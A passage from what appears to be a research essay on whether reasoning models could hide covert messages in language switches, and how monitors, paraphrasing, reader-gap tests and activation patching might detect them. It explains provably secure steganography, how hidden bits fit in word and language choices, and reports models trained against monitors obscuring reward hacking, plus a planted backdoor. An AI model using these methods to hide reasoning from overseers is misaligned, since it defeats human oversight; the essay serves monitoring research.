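Human text is a poor guide to how often a model should switch. QwQ-32B-Preview switches about eighty times less often than speakers in the dialogues, so by their standard every trace would be an anomaly. Human text is more useful for judging the form of a switch. In the Southeast Asian recordings, Mandarin was the matrix language in 77% of the utterances that the single-word method could classify. There is therefore ample human precedent for English terms in Chinese sentences, which QwQ often writes. Chinese words in English sentences were less common but not unusual. Deuchar found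 that switching habits also differ between communities, so the choice of human corpus would affect the result.

Other models are a closer match because they can work on the same problems. Lin and Jurgens's traces from 17 models could supply a first reference set. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero and QwQ-32B-Preview, both trained with RLVR, differ more than thirtyfold in the table, so a model could be far from the average just because its developer trained it differently.

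A developer can give identical problems to a model and an earlier version of it, which shares more of its training than other models do. This comparison would be good at revealing a sudden change in switching, but it couldn't explain it. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview switched about nine times as often as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares its base model, and RLVR is enough to explain the difference. Using saved copies from the same training run would narrow the gap between versions and avoid differences that arise because separate runs can drift in different directions. However, the comparison could still miss a code that developed slowly, because the code would become part of each new baseline.

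No single reference set is enough. The best test would probably compare the frequency of switches with that in earlier copies of the model, compare their grammar with that of switches in human text, and use other models to check whether a change is common in the field.

### Combining the evidence

A likelihood ratio compares how well two explanations predict the same evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | covert signal) / P(evidence | no covert signal)

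The test can use a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the evidence if the trace contains a covert signal by its probability if the trace is innocent. The innocent explanation has to include language drift and software errors as well as natural switching. A ratio of 10 means the evidence is ten times as common in covert traces as in innocent ones. A ratio below 1 counts against a covert signal.

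Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of covert switches break a constraint, compared with 10% of innocent ones. Each broken constraint multiplies the ratio by 3, and each switch that obeys the constraints multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A trace with three violations in ten switches has a ratio of 3³ × 0.78⁷, or about 4.7. With only one violation in ten, the ratio is about 0.3, so the trace is less suspicious than it was before the test.

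The result depends heavily on the reference set. If innocent traces break the constraint 20% of the time, the ratio for the trace with three violations falls to only 1.3, and evidence that looked moderately suspicious becomes almost worthless.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which they often aren't. One wrong language label could add two switches, create a false violation and lower the naturalness score. If each effect had a ratio of 5, multiplying them would give 125, even though all three came from the same mistake. A developer would have to fit the scores jointly on real traces so that shared errors counted only once.

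The probability of the evidence given a covert signal is the hardest number to obtain, because nobody has found a model spontaneously using language choice as a code. Researchers could train models to hide known messages in their language switches and measure the results. Until they do, a structural test can measure how unusual a trace is compared with traces without covert signals, but it can't give a reliable likelihood ratio.

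### How many flagged traces would be covert?

Even an accurate test would mostly raise false alarms if covert traces were rare. Suppose that one trace in 10,000 contains a covert signal, and that the test detects 90% of those but also flags 1% of innocent traces. In a million traces:

| | Traces | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | 100 | 90 |
| Innocent | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

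Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged traces, or 0.9%, are covert. A flagged trace is about ninety times as likely to be covert as a randomly chosen one, so the test helps, but an investigator would still have to read about 112 flagged traces to find one real case.

For half the flagged traces to be covert, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a developer would need to test about 33,000 innocent traces without a single false alarm. The developer would also need some way to know that those traces were innocent.

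Existing components perform far below this level. The grammar-only network picked the genuine sentence in 66.7% of Chinese-English pairs. Suppose, generously, that it could judge single switches equally well and that covert switches looked as odd as the altered sentences. A switch that looked odd would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, and one that looked normal would have a ratio of 1/2. In a covert trace, two out of three switches would look odd, so three switches would typically double the combined ratio. The test in the table has a ratio of 90 for each flagged trace. Matching it would take about twenty independent switches, but QwQ-32B-Preview averages seven on a Chinese problem.

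Pooling many traces from one model helps if the model sends covert signals often. In 10,000 innocent traces, the test would flag about 100, and that number would typically vary by about ten by chance. If one trace in 100 were covert, the total would rise to about 189, far more than chance would explain. If only one in 10,000 were covert, the total would rise by about one, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

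## Which hidden messages would such a test miss?

A structural test can find a message only if hiding it changes the structure of the text. If a model switched languages as often as usual and only where the grammar allows, but chose among those places to encode a message, the test would miss it. Cryptographers have proved more generally that, under certain assumptions, no examination of the text can reveal a hidden message.

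### How close does the text have to be?

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how well a message is hidden. It compares each text's probability in ordinary writing with its probability in writing that carries hidden messages. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Sullivan and Koller also used for drift. Here it is the extra surprisal of ordinary text to someone who expects message-carrying text. If the divergence is zero, every text is equally probable with and without a message, and the hiding is perfectly secure.

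The divergence limits what any detector can do. If α is the share of innocent traces that a detector flags and β is the share of covert traces that it misses, then:

α log₂(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) / β) ≤ D_KL(C ‖ S)

The left side is the divergence between the detector's yes-or-no verdicts on the two kinds of trace. Reducing a trace to a verdict can only throw information away, so the verdicts can't differ more than the traces do. For a detector that flags 1% of innocent traces, the bound works out as follows:

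| Divergence per trace | Most covert traces the detector can catch |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1% |
| 0.1 bits | 10% |
| 1 bit | 53% |
| 3.2 bits | 90% |

At zero divergence, the detector flags covert traces as often as innocent ones, which is no better than picking traces at random. The hypothetical test that caught 90% of covert traces needs a divergence of at least 3.2 bits.

These are upper bounds, and a structural test may fall well below them because it ignores most of the text. If the test uses only language labels and grammar, it can detect a message only through divergence in those features. A message could change the wording a great deal without changing either.

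Divergence adds up across independent traces. If hiding a message adds 0.1 bits of divergence to each trace, 32 traces total 3.2 bits, and a developer who examines them as a batch has a chance of noticing. Pooling doesn't help against perfect hiding, because each trace has zero divergence and so the total is also zero.

### Is perfect hiding possible?

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) proved in *Provably Secure Steganography* that secure hiding is possible if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. This computational security is slightly weaker than Cachin's perfect security. Texts with and without a hidden message may differ in principle, but no efficient program can tell them apart.

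Their method uses rejection sampling. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which defines a function that turns any piece of text into a 0 or a 1. The sender drafts an ordinary continuation and applies the function. If the result is the bit the sender wants to send, the sender keeps the draft. Otherwise, the sender tries another. Each draft is something the sender might have written anyway, and the choice between drafts looks random to anyone without the key. In a trace, one draft might contain "similar" and the next might contain 相似.

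The imagined opponent is a prison warden who reads every letter between two inmates. The warden knows the method and the probabilities of ordinary letters, and can even choose the hidden messages, but doesn't know the key. In a longer version of the paper, Hopper and colleagues also proved that the sender must be able to produce samples of ordinary text. The text must also be somewhat unpredictable, because if only one continuation is possible, the sender has no choices to encode a message with.

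In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022), Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues achieved perfect security for any text whose probabilities are known. The sender first encrypts the message so that it looks like random bits. A coupling then matches the bits to words so that each word keeps its usual probability.

For example, suppose a writer would normally use a Chinese word at a given point one time in four. The sender takes two encrypted bits and writes Chinese only if they are 00. Encrypted bits are random, so they are 00 one time in four, and Chinese appears exactly as often as before. A receiver who sees Chinese learns both bits, and one who sees English learns only that they weren't 00. On average the choice conveys 0.81 bits. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that every perfectly secure method uses a coupling of this kind, and that the most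 efficient ones use the coupling with the lowest entropy.

They tested an approximate version with the language model GPT-2, hiding random 80-bit messages in its English continuations of Wikipedia passages. The measured divergence was no larger than rounding error, while three earlier methods had divergences many orders of magnitude larger. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) agrees that the method is perfectly secure, but criticizes it for occasionally recovering bits incorrectly and for requiring too much computation to be practical with a full vocabulary.

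### Do reasoning models meet the assumptions?

A reasoning model meets one of the assumptions unusually well because it computes a probability for every possible next token, which gives it the information about its own ordinary writing that a human spy would lack.

When a model leaves a message for its own later steps, the same network writes and reads it, so the network's weights can serve as the shared key. But the developer has the weights too. The proofs hold only if the warden never gets the key, so they don't cover a developer who can work out the code from the network, however hard that may be. Two different models would also have to establish a shared secret before they could use such a code.

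The message has to be encrypted too, or its own patterns may show. If a model tracks a coin that lands mostly on heads and writes English for heads, English becomes more common. To avoid this, a network would have to scramble the bits inside its layers and unscramble them later.

The network also outputs probabilities rather than words, and a separate program normally draws a token from them at random. To send a particular bit, the network has to make one option nearly certain at the right moment. In Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary program outside GPT-2 did the encoding. Their proof shows that the text can carry an undetectable message, but not that training would teach a network to put one there.

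The proofs also assume that the warden only reads, whereas a developer can rewrite a trace before the model continues, and that everyone knows what ordinary text looks like. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say this second assumption is often unrealistic, since ordinary usage is hard to model and can change over time. A model might match its own usual writing perfectly and still look odd compared with a monitor's reference text.

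### How much could the switches carry?

Suppose a Chinese trace has 200 places where the grammar permits a switch to English, and the model normally switches at each with a probability of 3.5%, independently of the others. That makes seven switches on average, about as many as QwQ-32B-Preview makes on a Chinese problem. The most information that the pattern of switches can carry without changing these probabilities is its entropy:

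capacity = n × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

With n = 200 and p = 0.035, each place contributes about 0.22 bits, for a total of about 44 bits. The choice of places accounts for about 41 of these, since there are about 2.3 trillion ways to choose seven places out of 200. The rest come from normal variation in the number of switches.

A coupling could use all of this room without breaking any grammatical rule. It would not change the range of values of the code-mixing index, the integration index, burstiness, or any score based on which permitted places contain switches.

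Forty-four bits can encode only about nine random letters, but they are enough for three of the twelve-bit intermediate results from the multiplication example. Using the positions of rare switches conveys far more information per switch than the simple code described there, which needed about six English terms for one of those numbers. It is also harder, because the network has to keep track of which of the 200 places it has used.

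Two features of real traces would lower the capacity figure. QwQ's seven switches include switches back to Chinese after an English word, which are seldom free choices. If only half of the seven are free, the capacity is about 25 bits. Switches are also more common at certain places, such as technical terms. If ten of the 200 places each had an even chance of a switch, and the other two expected switches were spread over the remaining 190, the capacity would be about 26 bits.

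*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a perfectly secure method for hiding messages in sources where each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The method's capacity approaches the entropy of the source only as the blocks of text get longer, so a code confined to a single trace would probably carry less than the formula allows.

### Messages that need no switches

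A model can hide a message in its choice of synonyms without switching languages. If "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore" would be equally good at some point in a proof, choosing one of them conveys two bits. Twenty-two such choices carry as much information as the 200 switch points. If one word in ten of a 1,000-word English trace had a single equally good synonym, the trace could carry 100 bits, but it would contain no switches for a structural test to score.

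The GPT-2 experiments show that this is possible in practice, since their messages were hidden entirely in English. Rewarding a model for staying in one language would therefore close only one of many channels, and that channel can carry relatively little information.

Mixed-language traces have the same weakness. A monitor could check every switch in a trace, find them all natural, and still miss a message hidden in the English words between them.

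### A code that looks normal to the model itself

The proofs describe a sender who imitates ordinary text. A model that learns a code in training can evade some tests without such imitation, because the code becomes part of its own ordinary text.

Suppose a model writes a certain technical term in English 3.5% of the time, and is then trained to use English whenever a hidden coin shows heads. After training, it does so in 95% of those cases. The English word has a surprisal of 4.8 bits under the original model's probabilities but only 0.07 bits under the trained model's, so the coded switches would look normal when scored with the latter.

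An earlier copy of the model avoids this only if it predates the code, and the developer can't choose the right copy without knowing when the code appeared.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* calls the general problem circular. To describe innocent traces, a developer needs a collection of them, but collecting them requires already being able to recognize covert ones. Using a collection from another model may not work either, because normal reasoning varies widely between models and training methods.

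Text by bilingual people avoids this circularity, since there is no reason to suspect that the students on the Pennsylvania forums were passing on a model's intermediate results. But it mainly shows what form natural switches take, so it is little help in detecting a code that uses only grammatical switches.

### What happens if developers penalize the flagged switches?

A developer with a working test might be tempted to train the model not to trigger it. That would penalize only the switches the test detects.

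In a hypothetical group of eight attempts at a problem under GRPO, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a flagged switch loses 0.5. Four attempts use a code and are correct, two with ungrammatical switches, which are flagged, and two with grammatical switches, which are not. The other four use no code, and one of them is correct. The coded attempts with ungrammatical switches score 0.5 each, the average of all eight, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. It encourages the coded attempts with grammatical switches, which score 1. Over time, the model would keep using the code, but with switches that the test doesn't flag.

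In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that training a model against a monitor taught it to obscure the reasoning that the monitor penalized. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) points out that they didn't show that the model kept using the reasoning it had suppressed. The result therefore supports worries about concealment in general more than worries about codes.

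Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides newer evidence from the small training run in which hacking-related words fell by 61% even though signs of reward hacking increased. Dragan and Popa (2026) write in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A monitor that counted such words would have recorded a large improvement.

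Signs of hacking rose by 26%. Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, from 100 to 126. Cheng quotes the report's figures for the share of hacks that went unmentioned, which were 11.2% before and 36.4% after. At those rates, unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in hacking words would then have come from the model writing less about the hacks it still mentioned, or using different words for them. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

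Neither result involved language switching, and the Google run produced silence rather than a code. A penalty on switches could equally make a model stop switching, which would be harmless if the switches were innocent. The developer couldn't tell these outcomes apart, because the test would return the same clean result for a model that had given up a code and for one that had moved it into its choice of synonyms. It would therefore be safer to use flags only to decide which traces to investigate. Even then, repeatedly discarding versions of a model with many flags would apply a weaker form of the same pressure.

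### Would early attempts be clumsy?

All of this assumes a highly skilled hidden writer. Real models may be much less skilled, and a weak test can catch a clumsy code. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* found that models had more trouble learning to reason in disguised text than learning to hide a known message or to reason openly in code. So a model's early attempts at encoded reasoning might well be crude enough to disturb the grammar or frequency of its language switches.

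With a fair coin, the simple coin code puts about six of the twelve technical terms in a Chinese trace into English. If an innocent model uses English for each term only 3.5% of the time, a test that flags traces with three or more English terms will catch 98% of coded traces and flag fewer than 1% of innocent ones. This code is easy to detect because it uses English much more often than an innocent model would.

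That test assumes that whoever runs it already knows where to look. If they counted switches at all 200 places instead, they would have to set the threshold at 14 to keep false alarms near 1%, and would catch only a little over a third of the coded traces. QwQ also uses English most naturally for technical terms, so the innocent rate there is probably well above 3.5%, which would make the code harder to spot. Still, pooling thousands of traces would help if the model used such a code regularly.

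The argument that hidden signals will be clumsy is weaker for messages between models. A model passing on something it already knows doesn't have to reason in the disguised text, and hiding a known message is easier to learn than disguised reasoning. Models are also quickly getting better at controlling their traces, as GPT-6 Astra's scores show, so any period of clumsy signaling may be short.

The test is likely to detect a code only while it is crude, and a code that RLVR produced would go through its crudest stage during training, possibly before the model is released. To catch one, a developer would have to run the test on saved copies throughout training and keep the results out of the reward. Penalizing the model for codes the test detected would remove the crude versions first.

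## What evidence beyond sentence structure can settle a suspicious case?

The best evidence would come from replacing the foreign words in a trace with faithful translations and letting the model continue. If a word holds a hidden message that the model uses, replacing it should change what the model does next. A wrong answer alone wouldn't prove there was a hidden message, because ordinary switches can affect the answer too. No published study appears to have translated only the switched words in a trace, but researchers have run several similar tests.

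### Changing one word

A researcher could test whether the Chinese word in QwQ's "the ratio of 相似 triangles" affects the answer by cutting the trace right after it, replacing it with "similar", and letting the model write the rest. The cut is necessary because the original text after the word may already depend on it. The researcher would repeat this many times with both the Chinese and the English word, since a model that picks its words partly at random won't always reach the same answer.

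Deleting the word is simpler, but the result is harder to interpret, as with Jose's removal of illegible passages. After the deletion, "the ratio of triangles" lacks a fact the model may need. A wrong answer therefore shows only that the word mattered, and words usually matter because of what they mean.

Comparing several edits helps to separate the meaning of a word from its language:

| Edit to 相似 | Keeps the meaning? | Keeps a code based on language? |
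|---|---|---|
| Delete it | No | No |
| Replace it with "similar" | Yes | No |
| Replace it with 形状相同 ("the same shape") | Yes | Yes |
| Replace it with 全等 ("congruent") | No | Yes |

If replacing the word with "similar" changes the answer but replacing it with 形状相同 ("same shape") does not, the result is suspicious. If both replacements change the answer, the model is probably just sensitive to wording.

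The researcher also has to check the answer that a hidden signal would affect. If a trace about triangles secretly tracked a coin through its choice of language, translating the Chinese words wouldn't change the model's answer to the geometry problem. It would change what the model says about the coin, but a researcher would ask about the coin only if they already suspected it was involved.

Even then, the edit tests only how the model reads the trace. A model might have picked up a quirk that makes it guess "heads" after English words, without using English to record heads. To test whether the model also writes the code, the researcher would start the coin on the other side and see whether the model chooses the other language. If changing the coin's starting side changes the language, and editing the language changes the answer, the two results together would be strong evidence of a code.

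### Why a translation is never neutral

Translation can change the meaning. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes problems that models got wrong when reasoning in English but right when reasoning in the language of the question. In one, a man sent two letters to each of several people, but the model reasoning in English took this to mean two letters in total. Those models were translating whole questions, but translating a single word can also change the meaning, as with the ambiguous Chinese terms for "undefined".

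Even a perfect translation would change the computation. If it takes more tokens than the original, the network makes extra passes through its layers. The translation may also be a word the model would rarely have chosen, which was also a problem when Li and colleagues blocked QwQ's English tokens. And one word can set the language of what follows, as when QwQ wrote "maybe I made a mistake" in a Chinese trace and stayed in English. The model may then do better or worse because it is reasoning in a different language.

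A researcher therefore needs to know how often translating an ordinary switch changes the answer. When Li and colleagues blocked or forced single switches, about one in five interventions changed whether QwQ answered correctly. If translating a suspicious word has the same effect in one rerun, that doesn't distinguish it from an ordinary switch.

Chance adds to the problem. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe how OpenAI handles it in tests that change a prompt and watch the model's behavior. They run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, then compute:

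effect = share showing the behavior with the change − share without it

When a change has no real effect, about half the estimates come out above zero. One remedy is to count an effect only if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate varies by chance. Suppose a model answers correctly in 27 of 30 runs with 相似 and in 21 of 30 with "similar". The share of wrong answers is 0.2 higher with "similar" and the standard error is 0.1, so the effect is 2 times its standard error and just passes.

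If a developer tested 1,000 innocent switches this way, about 25 would pass by luck, and those 25 would appear to have large effects. Guan and colleagues avoid this by using 18 of every 30 runs to decide which cases to keep and the other 12 to measure the effect. With this method, they found that an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run was mostly noise. Late in training, the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, so there was little for a monitor to detect.

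### Paraphrasing whole traces

Paraphrasing a whole trace changes its wording but is meant to preserve its meaning. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, took 10,000 correct math traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had an older Claude model paraphrase them. Roger then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording had carried useful hidden information, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse, but the two scored almost the same on math problems.

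In the discussion below the post, Roger estimates how much hidden reasoning the test could have missed. If paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of any hidden code, the full code would add at most about five times the observed gap in accuracy, or roughly seven percentage points. Written reasoning as a whole adds more than 50 points.

Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with 11,000 math traces and a paraphraser that copied fewer long passages. The two versions again performed very similarly, this time on problems from AIME 2025, a math competition.

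These results give some evidence that those models' math reasoning doesn't hide a code in language switches. Roger told the paraphraser to use common formatting, including English, which would remove most switches. But Opus 4.6's traces already looked like ordinary readable text, so there may have been few switches to remove. The test also uses combined results from thousands of traces, so it can't show whether a particular trace contains a code.

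Paraphrasing a trace while the model is still writing it would be closer to what a suspicious case requires. Roger tried this briefly, but it seemed to distract the model. Even without paraphrasing, asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%.

Roger also deleted words at random from the traces before training a smaller base model on them. Deleting 5% of the words hurt the model's performance slightly, and deleting 20% hurt it much more. The drop was about the same for original and paraphrased traces. If the originals contained a fragile code, the drop should have been larger for them, so this is weak evidence against such a code.

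#### When paraphrasing misses the code

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* tested paraphrasing on codes known to be present. Its researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications so that each summary secretly recorded whether the applicant was English or Welsh. They also trained the model to read the code and decide whether to grant the loan. The right decision depended on nationality, and a reader without it could be right only about 70% of the time. The trained model was right every time before paraphrasing. These are its scores afterwards:

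| How the summary recorded nationality | Roger's style of paraphrasing | More aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lowercase | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral tone or invented financial risks | 100% | 95% |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

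Choosing between "employment" and "job" most resembles choosing between "similar" and 相似. The gentler paraphraser weakened that signal but didn't remove it. The aggressive one pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it sometimes swapped one word for the other, which reversed the message.

Aggressive paraphrasing also damaged the meaning of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the gentler version. For example, it turned "12 years" into "a decade and a half" and a year's expenses into a month's. A fall in accuracy after paraphrasing could therefore come from lost facts, and unchanged accuracy could mean the code survived. Translation into a single language removes any code carried by the choice of language, though it can still damage the meaning.

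### Does the trace help one reader more than another?

The same paper proposes comparing how much the trace helps the model that wrote it with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability that lacks the code. If the trace holds useful hidden information, it should help the model that wrote it more.

The central definition is:

usefulness to a reader = best score with the trace − best score without it

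steganographic gap = usefulness to the writer − usefulness to the trusted reader

The score is calculated for a chosen question, such as which side of the coin is up. Dividing the gap by the trace's usefulness to the writer gives a normalized gap. When the trace helps the writer, a normalized gap of 0 means it helps the writer and the trusted reader equally, and 1 means it doesn't help the trusted reader at all.

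The researchers tried this on the coin-flip task. They trained one model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Traces from the model with four code words raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and the other model's by 37, so the normalized gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a trusted reader that had learned no code words. Giving a trusted reader more time to think about such traces reduced the gap, because it more often worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant.

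In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write gloomy summaries for loan applicants it should reject and cheerful ones for those it should accept. An untrained copy interpreted the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap. A natural language switch should give the same result, because a good bilingual reader can use 相似 as easily as the model that wrote it.

The trusted reader has to be bilingual, or an innocent language switch could create a gap. A reader closely related to the model could hide a real gap, because it may share the model's code. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, other GPT-4.1 models extracted more from its traces than GPT-5 models did.

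We can combine this comparison with the translation test. Suppose the model and a bilingual reader both answer a question correctly 50% of the time without the trace. With the trace, the model scores 90% and the reader 70%, a 20-point gap. If translating one word of the trace lowers the model's score to 70% and leaves the reader's unchanged, the gap closes. That result would be much more suspicious than an equal drop in both scores.

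A related test is to have another model continue the trace. The paper describes work by West and colleagues, who count a trace as intelligible if a weaker model can take over midway without doing much worse. They trained a stronger model to write such traces by sometimes replacing its tokens with a weaker model's. The stronger model's performance fell but stayed above the weaker model's.

#### What the gap can miss

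Unlike any test of the text alone, the gap can reveal a message hidden perfectly by Cachin's standard. But the tester has to ask the right question. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* proves that for any finite list of questions, a trace can carry a hidden message that doesn't change the gap for any of them.

The tester also has to recreate the circumstances in which the model could use the signal. Suppose a hidden bit records only whether the secret answer matches a fact the model will learn later, such as whether a file exists. Without that fact, even the model that wrote the bit can't use it, so the gap is zero. Once the model learns whether the file exists, it can recover the answer.

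A model could also hide a code by deliberately doing badly when it reads its own trace. The researchers argue that this would be difficult, because a model that ignored its trace completely would look odd. To avoid suspicion, it would have to do about as well as the trusted reader, whose ability it might not know. All their experiments used codes that people had planted or encouraged, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a code that arose by itself.

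### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a hidden signal in the network's internal activity, for example with a probe trained to distinguish English from French text. Kulumba and colleagues used probes and more direct methods to trace the Latin backdoor that an earlier team had planted in Gaperon-8B during pretraining. Its trigger is three Latin words, nine tokens in total, which switch the output to French 98.9% of the time.

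The direct method is activation patching. The researchers ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in its place. They then repeated the noisy run, but copied in one part of the network's activity from the triggered run, and measured how far the preference for French returned:

recovery = 100 × (patched run − noisy run) / (triggered run − noisy run)

Each run's score measures how strongly the model favors French over English for the next word. A part with 100% recovery restores the whole effect.

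In the early layers, many components together gather the trigger onto its last token, each contributing at most about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the last layer accounts for about 62% of the final shift to French. For much of the way, the probes classify the activity as English, so a monitor that checked only for signs of French would miss the coming switch.

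The signal was still present. When the researchers replaced the activity at that one token with activity from a run without the trigger, the effect almost disappeared at any layer they tested. The replacement could also make the output nonsensical, since the same activity supports ordinary language.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies along a direction unrelated to the one that separates French from English. Their evidence for this is limited because they couldn't find a stable French direction for comparison in most of the layers where the probes failed. The patching results don't depend on this explanation.

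If a probe finds nothing in a suspicious switch, that is only weak evidence that the switch is innocent. Patching gives better evidence but is harder to apply. These researchers knew the trigger and could measure its effect on every run, whereas an investigator who finds an odd word in a trace would start without knowing the message or its effect. The researchers also studied only one 8-billion-parameter model.

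### One Chinese word in an English trace

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 gives a real example of reasoning that is hard to follow. During an automated audit, the model was investigating apparent tampering with an experiment's files. It worked out that the original list had seven "dead" features, and wrote that "the .bak证明 original dead=7". The extension ".bak" marks a backup file, and 证明 roughly means "prove". The tests below are hypothetical.

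English supplies the grammatical frame, and the Chinese verb is in the right place for both languages, so the switch satisfies the equivalence constraint. Under the Matrix Language Frame model, the missing "-s" of "proves" might count as a violation, but missing endings are unremarkable in clipped notes like these ("Not worth more cycles"). The better reason to flag the word is that Chinese is unexpected in an English trace. How strong that reason is depends on how often Mythos 5 switches languages this way. Anthropic reports unexpected language switching during training and found clearly more illegible reasoning in Mythos 5 than in three earlier models, so language drift is a plausible explanation.

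An investigator could test whether translating 证明 changes what the model reports about the files. They would cut the trace after 证明 and replace the word with "proves", "shows" and "confirms" in turn, because no single translation is exact. As a control, they would also replace it with 证实, another Chinese word for "confirms". They would then let the model continue many times from the original and each replacement, and compare the reports. Outsiders generally can't do this, because Anthropic doesn't let them start Mythos 5 from a partly written response.

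After the deletion, "The .bak original dead=7" is still fairly clear, and the number seven appears earlier in the trace. If the deletion changed the model's conclusion, lost meaning would be a less convincing explanation than in the case of the triangles, though it could still be the right one.

**Another reader.** The investigator would give the original and translated versions to a different model that reads both languages. The results could then point in several directions:

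| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No edit changes anything | The word is a harmless habit, or it carries a message for another reader or another question |
| Only deletion changes the conclusion | Mythos 5 used the word for its meaning |
| English translations and 证实 both change it | Mythos 5 is sensitive to small changes in wording |
| Only English translations change it, for both models | The language affects models in general |
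| Only English translations change it, and only for Mythos 5 | The language may be part of a private code |

**Internal checks.** For the last result in the table, the investigator could copy the model's internal activity at 证明 into a run that has "confirms" in its place. If this restored the original conclusion, the effect would pass through 证明. If it didn't, the effect might have reached the answer another way, such as by changing the language of the words that followed.

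The investigator could also train a probe to detect a suspected secret, such as whether Mythos 5 thinks it is being tested, from the model's activations just before it chooses the verb. They would need many traces in which the model could have written either 证明 or an English verb, to see whether its choice varied with the secret. If it did, and translating the word also changed the model's later behavior, they would have evidence that the model both encoded the secret in its word choice and later read it.
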